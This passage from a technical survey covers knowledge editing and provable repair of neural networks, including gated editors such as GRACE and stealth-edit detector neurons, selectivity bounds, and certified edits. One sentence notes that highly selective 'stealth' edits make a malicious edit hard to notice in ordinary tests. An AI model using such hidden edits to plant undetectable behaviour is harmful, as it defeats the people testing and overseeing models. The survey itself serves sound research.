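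Measurements show why a single growth factor can't describe every layer. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly perturbed the inputs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones, even though attention and the MLP each had local constants above 1 in every layer.

How much a change grows also depends on its direction. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (February 2026) injected changes of equal size into a model's hidden vectors. Changes that turned the vector grew 24.8-fold by the final layer, while those that only changed its length grew 7.8-fold. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), by contrast, an injected change faded along its original direction over the following layers, though it could still have grown in other directions.

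A Lipschitz bound treats all directions alike, which may hide some damage. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compare an edit's effect in each direction with how much the hidden vectors normally vary there. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, normal variation is about four million times larger in the strongest direction than in the weakest, so a change that is negligible in the strongest direction can far exceed normal variation in the weakest. They argue that later layers pass this distortion on. Over runs of sequential edits, greater relative distortion was correlated with lower locality for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73), but not for AlphaEdit (0.03). However, distortion and damage may both increase with the number of edits, so the correlations are weak evidence that one causes the other.

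### From logits to answers

A useful bound on the final vector, if someone had one, would also limit how much each token's score, or logit, can change, because the model computes the logits by multiplying that vector by a matrix. If no logit changes by more than η, the top token can lose at most η and its closest rival can gain at most η, so the top token can't change if its lead is more than 2η. If the bound instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole logit change, Brau and colleagues show that a lead of more than √2 times that length is enough.

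One token's lead over another is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives "Seattle" 90% and no other token more than 1%, "Seattle" leads by at least 4.5 and stays the most likely token as long as no logit moves by more than about 2.2. If no logit moves by more than η, no token's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(2η), which matters when a product samples its answers.

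However, finding the lead requires running the model on the prompt, and some leads are tiny. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. In TinyLlama, the median lead was about 0.00001 at the steps where the two versions first chose different tokens, and about 5.9 at comparable steps where they agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases of disagreement, the top two tokens were exactly tied. So even an excellent bound on logits can't show that an edit leaves every answer unchanged, and any guarantee has to exclude prompts on which the original model's top two tokens were nearly tied.

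### One token can redirect a whole text

A language model adds each token it generates to its own input. Once the edited model generates a different token from the original, the two models are continuing different texts, and a bound that compares them on the same input no longer applies. Jaca and colleagues found that in about 90% of their pairs of runs, the perturbation left the tokens unchanged at first, then one token differed and the texts quickly diverged.

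Rounding alone can make a model's outputs diverge. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compared different ways of running the same model on 150 prompts, always choosing the most likely token. Within 128 tokens, 60% to 69% of the outputs had changed, although rerunning the model in the same way changed none. With one of the methods, 32% of outputs had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128, a risk of about 0.7% per token. More precise arithmetic makes divergence much less common. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of a model's answers to maths problems diverged in a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit one.

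The margin argument can still cover a complete text. This requires running the original model and recording its lead at every step. If every lead is more than 2η, the edited model must produce the same text when it always takes the top token, because the two models have the same input until their outputs first differ. A single lead of 2η or less anywhere in the text breaks the guarantee.

With sampling, the changes in token probability multiply instead. If no logit moves by more than 0.01, each token's probability changes by at most 2%, but the probability of a particular 500-token text could change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

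Two different texts can still give the same answer. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B in both number formats to write code, only 26.2% of the programs were identical, but the test results agreed for 97.6% of the problems. Agreement was lower on a set of school math word problems, where switching formats changed whether the same model's final answer was right for 19% of them.

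## Can an edit be made to act only on the inputs it targets?

A gated edit changes the model's computation only when a detector finds that the input is close enough to a stored key. The editor stores one key for each edit, usually the vector that the edited prompt produces at some layer.

While the gate stays shut, the layer's output is the same as before the edit, so later layers receive the same input and the model's answer doesn't change. This guarantee doesn't require any Lipschitz constants. The spanning argument and Guo's edit budget don't apply to gates, because both assume that the edit changes the layer's output linearly.

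A gate can also separate two questions about the same subject if it reads the end of the prompt instead of the end of the subject's name. ROME can't separate them because they share a key. The hard part is getting the gate to open on the right inputs.

### SERAC and GRACE

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which decides outside the original model whether an edit applies to an input. It stores edits in a memory as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". A small trained network, the scope classifier, estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers. Otherwise, a second model answers after reading both the input and the most relevant edit. Making edits one by one gives exactly the same system as making them together, because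 each edit only adds an entry to the memory.

With ten edits to a question-answering model, SERAC answered 98.6% of in-scope questions correctly and changed 0.9% of the answers to other randomly chosen questions. When both the in-scope and out-of-scope questions were harder, the figures were 91.3% and 2.8%. Most of the errors came from the classifier. It correctly rejected 96.7% of the closely related but out-of-scope questions, but only 70.6% of such claims in a fact-checking task, where two claims may differ only in a number.

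GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), moves the gate inside the model. It stores keys, which are vectors that entered a chosen layer, each with a radius and a trained value. If a new input's vector falls within the radius of the nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. When a new edit is close to an old one, the old key's radius grows if both edits have the same answer. If the answers differ, the radius shrinks so that each key covers half the distance between the two keys.

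GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can still have side effects. Hartvigsen and colleagues used it to make 381 corrections to a model that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic. The model's accuracy on older documents fell from 99% to 81%. Because the original weights hadn't changed, the whole drop came from gates opening on the wrong documents.

### The detector neuron and the jet-pack block

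Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, build a gate out of ordinary network parts. They take the vector at the prompt's last token and rescale it to length 1, so that every prompt becomes a point on a sphere. If τ is the point for the edited prompt and x the point for another prompt, a detector neuron computes

α(x·τ − 1 + θ)

and passes the result through an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Here x·τ is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so the neuron responds only when that cosine exceeds 1 − θ. With the paper's θ of 0.005, the angle has to be below 5.7 degrees. The constant α sets how strong the response is. When the neuron responds, it adds a vector that training has chosen to produce the new answer.

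The detectors can go in a new block between existing layers, which Sutton and colleagues call a jet-pack block:

J(x) = x + W₂ ReLU(W₁ρ(x) + b)

In this formula, x is the vector before rescaling. Each row of W₁, with its entry in b, is one detector, and the matching column of W₂ is the vector that detector adds. The function ρ subtracts the average vector of some Wikipedia prompts before rescaling, which spreads prompts more widely over the sphere. Deleting a detector's row and the matching column removes an edit completely. Multiplying W₁ by its transpose shows which edits would trigger each other's detectors.

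A single block held 10,000 CounterFact edits in each of three models, and at least 99.8% of them worked. Perplexity on other CounterFact prompts rose by at most 0.12%.

### What is exact when the gate is shut

A shut gate changes nothing only if its output is exactly zero and the edit has not altered anything else. The gate must also have been shut at every earlier token, because attention carries changes forward.

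ReLU meets the first condition. The smoother functions in most language models, such as GELU and SiLU, only approach zero, but in practice this matters only for prompts just outside the threshold. With the paper's settings, the detector's input is 50 at the edited prompt and −10 at a cosine similarity of 0.994, where SiLU's output is about −0.0005. For much less similar prompts, the output is numerically indistinguishable from zero. A hard switch is another solution. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) trains a gate whose score becomes 0 or 1 before it multiplies the edit.

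The second condition fails when an edit reuses an existing neuron. Sutton and colleagues tested these "in-place" edits, which overwrite the neuron with the smallest input weights. The model loses whatever that neuron contributed, whether or not the gate is open. In GPT-J, three edited models and one with the neuron set to zero all scored 48.44% on a short science test, compared with 48.90% for the original. The average effect is small. One in-place edit raised GPT-J's perplexity on other prompts by 0.08%, while one ROME edit raised it by 6.8%. A jet-pack block avoids this loss because it adds neurons instead of replacing them.

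Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, puts the gate at the model's output. The editor, INLAY, leaves the weights unchanged and raises the score of the stored answer's next token when the gate is open. When the gate is shut, the output is bit-for-bit identical to the unedited model's. If the gate opens by mistake, INLAY changes only one token's score at each step, but by enough to make the model choose that token.

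### How often a gate opens by accident

For a detector neuron, Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on how often it opens. The limit depends on how tightly prompts cluster. Draw two prompts at random from some distribution, and let q be the probability that their vectors x and y satisfy x·y − y·y ≥ δ. On the unit sphere, this means that the cosine of the angle between them is at least 1 + δ. The intrinsic dimension of the distribution is

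n = −1 − log₂ q.

n is higher when fewer pairs are close. The definition is calibrated so that n = d for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball when δ is zero. For real prompts, n is usually far below the number of coordinates, and it depends on the layer, the distribution of prompts and the threshold.

The selectivity theorem sets δ = 2θ(θ − 2). The chance that a prompt from the distribution sets off a given detector is then at most

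2^(−(1+n)/2).

This bound is the square root of q. To prove it, let P be the chance that one random prompt sets off the detector. Two independent prompts both set it off with probability P². If they do, each lies within a certain angle of τ, so they lie within twice that angle of each other (11.5 degrees when θ is 0.005). The chosen δ makes q the probability that two random prompts are at least that close. Therefore P² ≤ q, so P ≤ √q.

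Adding the limits for individual detectors gives a limit for all of them together. The table shows the results, including two values of n that Sutton and colleagues measured in layer 18 of GPT-J.

| Intrinsic dimension n | Limit for one detector | Limit for 1,000 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 13.9 (measured, GRACE's vectors) | 0.57% | none |
| 16.7 (measured, jet-pack's vectors) | 0.22% | none |
| 19 | about 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
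| 39 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |

At the measured value of 16.7, the combined limit stays below 1% for only four edits. The limit is also weak in early layers, particularly in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. More detectors there were also set off by other edits' prompts. The limit weakens quickly as the gate widens. Raising θ from 0.005 to 0.05, which allows angles up to 18 degrees, gives a limit of about 10% or more in most layers for prompts from the editing benchmarks.

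Measured rates were much lower. In the experiment with 10,000 edits, no Wikipedia prompt set off any detector, and between 0.02% and 0.08% of the other CounterFact prompts did. The paper lists these rates beside theoretical limits of 0.18% to 0.48% on CounterFact, but each limit applies to a single detector. Added up over 10,000 detectors, the limits exceed 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the block as a whole.

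One reason for the gap is that the theorem covers the worst possible edited prompt. If the edited prompts are random draws from the same distribution as the other prompts, a detector's false-positive rate is at most q on average, not the square root of q. For GPT-J on CounterFact, this reduces the limit for one detector from 0.27% to about 7 in a million, and the total for 10,000 detectors to about 7%. This total is still far above the measured 0.02%, and because it is an average over possible edits, an unlucky choice of edits could exceed it.

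Sutton and colleagues also tried 1,000 detectors on prompts from the Pile, a varied collection of text and code. None fired on any of about 9,700 prompts in Llama-3 8B or 8,600 in GPT-J. In Mamba, the average detector fired on 0.016% of 10,000 prompts. At that rate, 1,000 detectors would together affect about 15% of prompts if they fired on different ones.

The guarantee also weakens as the text gets longer, because the theorem limits the chance of a false alarm at a single token and the jet-pack block runs at every token. Even with n = 39, adding up the limits for 1,000 detectors over a 500-token text gives an upper limit of 48% on the chance of at least one false alarm.

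A sample of the usual size is too small to confirm such a high n. Only one pair of prompts in about a trillion would be close, and the 20,000 Wikipedia prompts that Sutton and colleagues used form only 200 million pairs. The theorem is therefore subject to the limits of sampling, unlike patches to small networks that come with an exactly defined region. Even if false alarms are rare on Wikipedia text, they may be frequent on questions that closely resemble the edited one.

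High selectivity also makes a malicious edit hard to notice, because ordinary tests will hardly ever trigger it.

### Narrow gates miss rewordings

A gate narrow enough to protect other prompts also tends to miss rewordings of the prompt it targets. Sutton and colleagues intend each edit to change the response to a single prompt, and they did not measure generality, which is how well an edit carries over to rewordings. *HoReN* measured it for GRACE on four models after 1,000 ZsRE edits and found 100% locality but only 2% to 5% generality. Updating implied facts is even harder. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID but does not change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

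A wider gate lets in more rewordings but also more unrelated prompts. When Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits with different starting radii, larger radii improved answers to unseen rewordings but caused more interference. No width works perfectly unless every rewording is closer to the key than every out-of-scope prompt. Yan and colleagues derived much the same condition for linear edits, and real prompts often violate it. A better measure of closeness could make violations less common, and researchers have tried to find one in recent gated editors.

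*HoReN* keeps GRACE's table of keys but compares only the directions of vectors. On Llama-3.1 8B, this raised generality after 1,000 ZsRE edits from 7% to 33%. It then moves each query a tenth of the way towards a similarity-weighted average of the stored keys, which raised generality to 93% with locality still at 99%. This second step partly amounts to widening the gate, since it has the same effect as lowering the required cosine similarity from 0.85 to about 0.82 when one key dominates the average. The paper proves that repeating the standard version of this step indefinitely would draw every query in among the stored keys, including unrelated ones, so *HoReN* does it only once.

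The trade-off reappeared on harder tests. On ZsRE, locality fell to 89% after 50,000 edits, even though the locality questions have little to do with the edits. On WikiBigEdit, whose locality questions share subjects and relations with the edits, locality was between 63% and 68% after 500 to 3,000 edits.

Singh argues that the usual benchmarks cannot measure whether a gate rejects the right inputs. For 1,689 questions from three benchmarks, INLAY tried every available action, including answering from the stored edit and leaving the model alone. Leaving the model alone was never the only action that worked, because every question asked for the new answer. A perfect gate therefore scored the same as a rule that always used an edit. When Singh hid the relevant edit for half the questions, a perfect gate gained 4.2 percentage points.

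The claim is slightly overstated, since CounterFact also has separate neighbourhood prompts. But those prompts are about other subjects, and Singh finds that INLAY's hardest cases are questions that ask for a different fact about the edited subject.

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) trains a gate on these cases. It separates the write, which is the change an edit makes, from the address, which determines where that change applies. The address learns to accept rewordings of the edited request and to reject prompts about the same subject with a different relation. The method then sets each gate's threshold using vectors recorded while the model generates text. The gate is exactly zero below a small cut-off. Once the gates are fixed, a separate step fits the writes.

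ALOE, which uses a gate, was tested with 839 to 1,301 edits on each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its reliability was 95.5% to 99.9% and its locality was 98.1% to 100%, but its generality was only 22% to 47%. On Llama-3.1 8B, AlphaEdit, which has no gate, had higher generality (80% to 90%) but lower locality (33% to 58%). Gating was not always the better choice, because on Llama-2 7B with ZsRE edits, both methods had perfect locality and AlphaEdit's generality was 89%, compared with 46% for ALOE.

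Separating the address from the write shows why ALOE misses rewordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original requests and 0.06 for rewordings, so most rewordings never received the edit. Removing the step that sets the thresholds slightly improved generality but reduced locality by 96.5 percentage points.

In the same measurements, covering 256 CounterFact cases, the median change in the model's final hidden state on locality prompts was zero because the gate usually stayed shut, but the mean was 11.5% because it sometimes opened by mistake. The next token stayed the same 96.5% of the time.

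Li and colleagues also tested the learned address by itself, on edits and subjects it had not seen in training. It accepted 99.1% of in-scope prompts, and wrongly accepted 4.2% of prompts paired with an edit that had the same subject but a different relation. At that rate, if the model stored 24 other facts about the Space Needle, an edit to its location would affect one of them on average.

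## Can an edit be proved safe over a whole region of inputs?

Testing a gate only estimates how often it opens by mistake, while a proof over a region rules out exceptions inside that region. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks, in work called provable repair, mostly to correct image classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance controllers.

Most of this work relies on ReLU neurons, which are on when they pass their input through and off when they return zero. While the same neurons stay on, the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Inputs that share an on-off pattern form a linear region with flat sides and corners. If the output satisfies a set of linear limits at every corner, it satisfies them everywhere in the region, so a finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs.

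### A guaranteed fix with measured damage

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, guarantee that a repaired network gives the required outputs on a chosen set of inputs. This is difficult because changing one weight in a ReLU network changes the affine function inside linear regions and also moves the borders between them.

They remove the second effect by running two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The second uses the same on/off pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes only one layer, in this copy alone. For any given input, the output is then linear in the weight changes. Linear programming, a standard method of optimising under linear constraints, finds the smallest change that meets every requirement, or proves that no change to that layer can.

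Their simplest example has one input, x, and three hidden neurons. The network returns −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5, and the repair should bring the first output down to between −1 and −0.8 and the second up to between −0.2 and 0. If a and b are the changes to the input weights of the second and third neurons, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b.

The smallest total change that works is a = 0.6 and b = 1.13. But this also changes the output at every other positive x, by −0.6x up to x = 1 and by +0.53x beyond it. The repaired function jumps by 1.13 at x = 1 because the border stays in place while the functions on either side shift in opposite directions.

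Keeping the weight change small therefore limits side effects only indirectly, and Sotoudeh and Thakur measure them instead of bounding them. They repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier, on 752 difficult photographs, only 18.6% of which it had labelled correctly. The repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points from 93.6%. Fine-tuning on the same difficult photographs lowered it by 13 to 15 points.

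They also repaired whole line segments, each running from a clean handwritten digit to a foggy copy of it. For 100 segments, checking 16,024 points was enough to prove that every image on those segments got the right label. Accuracy on clean digits fell by 2.4 or 5.9 points, depending on which layer was edited. The method can handle only lines and flat two-dimensional slices, because finding all the linear regions takes too long in higher dimensions.

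### A patch that is exactly zero elsewhere

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) proves a limit on how a repair affects other inputs. Its method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that acts only around the linear region containing the faulty input.

Their worked example is the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

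with both inputs between 0 and 1. The output is supposed to stay between 0 and 2. In the region where both neurons are on, f equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9) and 3 at (1, 1). The patch they add there is p = −½x₁ − ½x₂. It lowers the output by 0.9 at the first point, to 1.7, and by 1 at the second, to exactly 2.

Added everywhere, this patch would also change outputs that were already correct. REASSURE therefore builds a support function g, which equals 1 throughout the faulty region and falls steeply to 0 just outside it. The repaired network is

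f + ReLU(p + g − 1) − ReLU(−p + g − 1).

Inside the region, g is 1 and the two added terms reduce to p. Where g is 0, both terms are 0, because the absolute value of p is never more than 1. With the slope used in the example, the patch still lowers the output from 0.33 to 0.10 at (0.33, 0.33), just outside the region, but it has no effect at (0.3, 0.3).

The published patch breaks the lower limit at (0.2, 0.4), another corner of the faulty region, where it lowers f from 0 to −0.3. The patch 0.25 − 1.25x₁ satisfies both limits at all four corners, and its maximum size is no greater than the published patch's. It gives an output of 1.725 at (0.9, 0.9). The method's own linear program would have rejected the published patch, so the mistake is in the illustration and not in the theorem.

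According to the theorem, if the slope of g is steep enough, the output stays exactly the same on every linear region that does not touch the repaired one. The output may change on regions that do touch it, but any that met the specification before the repair still meet it afterwards. This locality bound covers every input the network can receive. The required steepness depends on the narrowest gap between the repaired region and the regions that don't touch it.

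*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where REASSURE fails to make the fix. If two inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, the tool returns an incorrect network instead of reporting the conflict. It fails in a similar way when a faulty region overlaps two larger areas with different specifications.

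The repairs also don't carry over to similar inputs, which is a bigger problem. Tao and colleagues used REASSURE to correct 100 foggy digits and then tested 9,000 other foggy digits. Accuracy did not improve on those digits or fall on clean ones. A lookup table that stored the 100 corrections got the same accuracy on both sets. Fu and Li's own results fit this. When they repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 misclassified images from a test set of 10,000, test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. Those gains are about what the repaired images alone would contribute.

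Patches also add parameters to the model. Repairing 500 linear regions enlarged one digit classifier from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and the repaired model took a minute to classify a single image.

For a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer instead of the input. This takes less computation and may help the repair carry over to images with similar features. But the guarantee then applies to hidden vectors, so it no longer limits which images the patch can affect.

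### Larger networks with weaker guarantees

APRNN, a method from Tao and colleagues, is designed to repair a network without changing its size. It can change the weights of several layers, one layer per step, and each step also changes biases in that layer and later ones. The method constrains the changes so that the network becomes affine over each region to be repaired. Checking the region's corners is then enough, without listing the linear regions inside it.

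APRNN was used to repair a controller from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid an intruder. The controller has 13,350 parameters and five inputs. In 102 seconds, APRNN produced a version that provably obeys five safety rules over the whole valid input space. This guarantee is close to the ideal for a fix, but it is not a locality bound, because it doesn't rule out the edit changing one permitted piece of advice to another.

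A repair can be proved correct in one region and still cause errors in another. In a narrower repair of the same controller, APRNN made it obey the rules throughout 24 small boxes. Tao and colleagues then checked about 284 million points outside those boxes where the original controller had obeyed the rules. The repaired controller broke a rule at 0.60% of them, or about 1.7 million points.

The number of corners limits how many dimensions the region can have. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so a proof that allowed 16 of a digit image's 784 pixels to vary had to handle 65,536 corners and took 3.7 hours. The method also works poorly with smooth activation functions such as GELU. Correcting a small GELU network on 100 foggy digits lowered its accuracy on clean digits by 42 percentage points.

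Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, avoid using corners by writing upper and lower bounds on each layer's output as linear constraints, with the new weights as unknowns. They then use a linear program to search for weights that keep the final bounds within the required limits. The program stays manageable for large networks because they edit only the last few layers.

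On a classifier with 51.9 million parameters, the method guaranteed the right label for 50 foggy images, even if every pixel value shifted by up to 1/255. The edit reduced accuracy on the test set only slightly, from 28.9% to 28.2%, but it reduced the share of test images that the network provably classified correctly under such shifts from 20.5% to 16.8%.

They also edited a 12-layer BERT model that labels sentences as positive or negative. After the edit, each of the 66 chosen sentences had a label guaranteed to hold for all inputs within 0.0001 of it in each coordinate, but 60 of them already had that guarantee. Test accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%.

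More recent work on transformers mostly gives guarantees for listed inputs. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) edit the layer just before the classifier in small language models. They specify one set of inputs to correct and another whose labels must not change. The calculation relies on a linear approximation, so they check the finished network directly on the listed inputs. For each corrected input, they also derive a certified radius by dividing the correct label's lead by twice a Lipschitz constant for the last two layers. The fix is guaranteed to hold within that radius of the vector entering the edited layer, but this guarantee doesn't protect unrelated inputs.

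*Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) applies its method to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. For these models, it guarantees how strongly the output responds to each part of a chosen input. This guarantee constrains gradients at particular points and does not cover a region of inputs.

Even for a finite list of inputs, the calculation can be too slow. *PRoViT*, a provable repair method for image transformers, has a variant that uses only linear programming. In the experiments in *RepTran* (2026), this variant ran out of time on five of nine benchmarks, even though it edited only part of the final block.

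The table compares the largest networks with what the proofs cover. The size of the first digit classifier follows from its layer widths.

| Work | Network | Where the fix is proved | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | SqueezeNet, 0.73 million parameters | 752 images | Measured |
| Fu and Li | Digit classifier, about 0.27 million | Linear regions around 100 images | Proved zero on regions that don't touch these |
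| Fu and Li | AlexNet variant, about 60 million | 50 images | Measured |
| Tao and colleagues | ACAS Xu controller, 0.013 million | The whole input space | No limit on permitted changes of advice |
| Tao and colleagues | VGG19, 143.7 million | 50 images | Measured |
| Tao and Thakur | Image classifier, 51.9 million | Small boxes around 50 images | Measured |

### Proving that one skill goes and another stays

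In *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (October 2026), Uddin and colleagues prove both that an edit has its intended effect and that it preserves something else the network does. They train small networks with two skills, each with its own output. A skill might be detecting that a text has more opening quotation marks than closing ones. A skill "fires" when its output is above zero.

Each claim to be proved says that one output has a particular sign throughout one region of inputs. For example, an edit has removed skill A over a region if A's output is zero or less at every point there. It has preserved skill B if B's output is still positive throughout the region where it should be, and zero or less throughout the region where it should not be positive. This is weaker than requiring B's output to stay unchanged, since a positive output could shrink almost to zero and B would still count as preserved.

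The certified radius measures how far the region can grow in every direction before the claim fails. In one of the toy networks, skill B should fire when the second input is above 0.5, and the claim covers cases where that input is at least 0.6. The region can grow by at most 0.1 before it includes cases where B should not fire. Damage to skill B would lower the certified radius, which is 0.0961 both before and after the edit.

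To prove a claim exactly, Uddin and colleagues use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. They use it to search for an input in the region that breaks the claim. If the solver shows that none exists, the claim is proved. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample. The solver is therefore more informative than a test set, since they also prove that no finite set of deterministic black-box tests can certify a removal.

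The solver works with exact fractions, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network. The main proofs on the toy networks and the first transformer therefore require a small safety margin, far larger than the rounding error.

Their largest exact cases are tiny transformers without softmax or LayerNorm, the parts of a standard transformer that involve exponentials and division. For one of these, they prove the claims for every possible sequence of six tokens and a ball of noise around each. Handling each choice of token separately was too slow at every size they tried, so they let each position hold any weighted mixture of the token vectors. This region contains all the real sequences, so a proof for the whole region also covers them.

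For a standard transformer, the paper instead uses bound propagation with linear upper and lower bounds. These bounds are always valid but can be loose, so a failed proof doesn't mean the claim is false. The table gives the radii.

| Network | Method | Input dimensions varied | Removal radius | Preservation radius (before the edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 16 hidden neurons | Exact | 2 | At least 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996) |
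| Three inputs, two hidden layers | Exact | 3 | At least 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938) |
| Small transformer, 8 wide, 2 heads | Exact | 48 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344) |
| Transformer that adds modulo 5, 8 wide, 2 heads | Exact | 40 | At least 0.05 | At least 0.002 |
| Standard transformer, 64 wide, 4 heads, 2 layers | Bound propagation | 448 | At least 0.0091 | At least 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

In the standard transformer, the edit reduced skill A to chance and left skill B at 100% accuracy. To see how loose the bounds were, Uddin and colleagues searched for inputs that broke each claim. The nearest they found were all outside the certified radii, at distances of 0.03 for removal and 0.05 and 0.1 for the two preservation claims, so the true radii could be about three to ten times the certified ones. Such looseness is normal. *SoK* (2020), a survey of robustness proofs, reports that one of the tightest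 linear methods usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact solver does.

Removing a skill doesn't always stop the network from using the information behind it. Uddin and colleagues tested this by comparing two copies of the edited network whose inputs differ only in the feature that skill A should ignore. In the small exact transformer, the feature no longer affected skill A's output. In a toy network where the two skills shared neurons, the edit provably removed skill A, but the feature could still change A's output by 10, compared with 63 before the edit. The output stayed below zero, so the skill never fired.

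### Where the exact solver stops

The solver has to consider two cases for each ReLU, so the number of combinations can double with every added neuron. To find the solver's limit, Uddin and colleagues ran it for up to five minutes per attempt to prove that an unedited transformer had skill A.

With a width of 8, one attention head and six tokens, the proof took 40 seconds without noise and 230 seconds with noise of 0.005. At eight tokens, the mixtures of token vectors were too loose to prove anything. When the six-token network was widened from 8 to 12, the proof took 31 seconds without noise, but the solver timed out with noise. With a width of 16, two heads and eight tokens, the solver timed out even without noise.

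Bound propagation reached 448 dimensions, about nine times as many as the largest exact case with noise. A 1,000-token prompt in Llama-3 8B has about four million dimensions.

The kind of edit also changed with the size of the network. In the small exact transformer, a search found a circuit for skill A, made up of one attention head and three MLP neurons, and the edit switched it off. In the standard transformer, no set of heads and neurons separated the two skills, so the edit blocked attention at particular positions instead. A proof of what that edit does is still valid, but the edit depends on knowing where the relevant tokens are in the text.

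### Ablation, steering and shared neurons

Safety researchers often suppress a behaviour either by ablation, which switches off chosen neurons, or by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations. Uddin and colleagues work out exactly what each does to another skill in a network with one hidden layer. There, the output for skill B is

w₁ ReLU(z₁) + w₂ ReLU(z₂) + … + a constant,

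where zⱼ is the input to hidden neuron j and wⱼ is the weight with which skill B reads that neuron.

Ablating a neuron removes its term. If wⱼ is zero for every ablated neuron, B's output is unchanged on every input. The locality bound for skill B is then exactly zero, and anyone can check this by looking at the weights.

Steering adds s·vⱼ to each zⱼ, where v is the direction and s is the dose. While no steered neuron switches on or off, B's output shifts by s times the sum of wⱼvⱼ over the neurons that are on. The shift is therefore proportional to the dose, at a rate that depends on the input. Once a neuron switches, the rate changes.

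Suppose that B's output is ReLU(z₁) − 2 ReLU(z₂), and that z₁ = 3 and z₂ = −1 at some input, so the output is 3. Steering with dose s subtracts 0.5s from z₁ and adds 0.5s to z₂. The output falls by 0.5 per unit of dose until the second neuron switches on at a dose of 2. It then falls three times as fast and reaches zero at a dose of about 3.3. Extrapolating from the damage at small doses would predict that the skill survives up to a dose of 6, which is nearly twice the true limit.

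Increasing the steering dose can bring back a skill that a smaller dose removed. Uddin and colleagues construct a network in which steering removes skill A at a dose of 1, fails to remove it at 2, and removes it again at 2.5 and above. At a dose of 2, the steering has silenced the neuron that suppresses the skill, but a neuron that promotes it is still active.

Which neurons an edit touches matters more than whether the edit is surgical or steering, although the paper presents its result as a separation between the two. Steering also leaves skill B exactly unchanged if B reads none of the steered neurons. If the steering pushes down only the neurons of skill A, a large enough dose has exactly the same effect as ablating them. Ablation changes skill B's output on some inputs if B reads an ablated neuron that was active on those inputs.

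Steering does worse in practice because the usual vectors affect many neurons at once. One common vector is the difference between the average activations on inputs with and without the behaviour. In a toy network, steering with such a vector reduced the certified radius for skill B from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16, and a high enough dose broke the skill. In the small exact transformer, no dose removed skill A while preserving skill B. Ablation did both, although it reduced B's radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125.

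That drop means the zero-damage condition did not carry over to the transformer. The theorem covers only one hidden layer, and extending it to deeper networks remains an open problem because any change passes through all the later layers. In a large language model, every later layer reads from the same residual stream and many features share the same directions, so a circuit that no other skill depends on, even indirectly, may be hard to find.

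### How many prompts fit in a region

Each certified ball around the standard transformer's inputs contains no text except the original prompt. Swapping one token for its nearest neighbour moves the input vectors by 2.94, about 324 times the certified removal radius of 0.0091. Running the edited model once on the original prompt would therefore test all the text in the ball. Even if the true radius is 0.03, the distance to the nearest other prompt is about 100 times the radius. Such a proof is more relevant to small numerical disturbances inside the model than to rewordings or jailbreaks.

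Linear regions have the same problem. Their number can grow exponentially with a network's depth, so each tends to cover a small part of the input space. Repairing the regions around 100 foggy images of digits fixed none of the other foggy images, even in a network of fewer than 100,000 parameters. Language models have far more neurons, and their prompts lie much further apart than similar images. Standard transformers don't have exact linear regions, because softmax, normalisation and smooth activation functions aren't piecewise linear.

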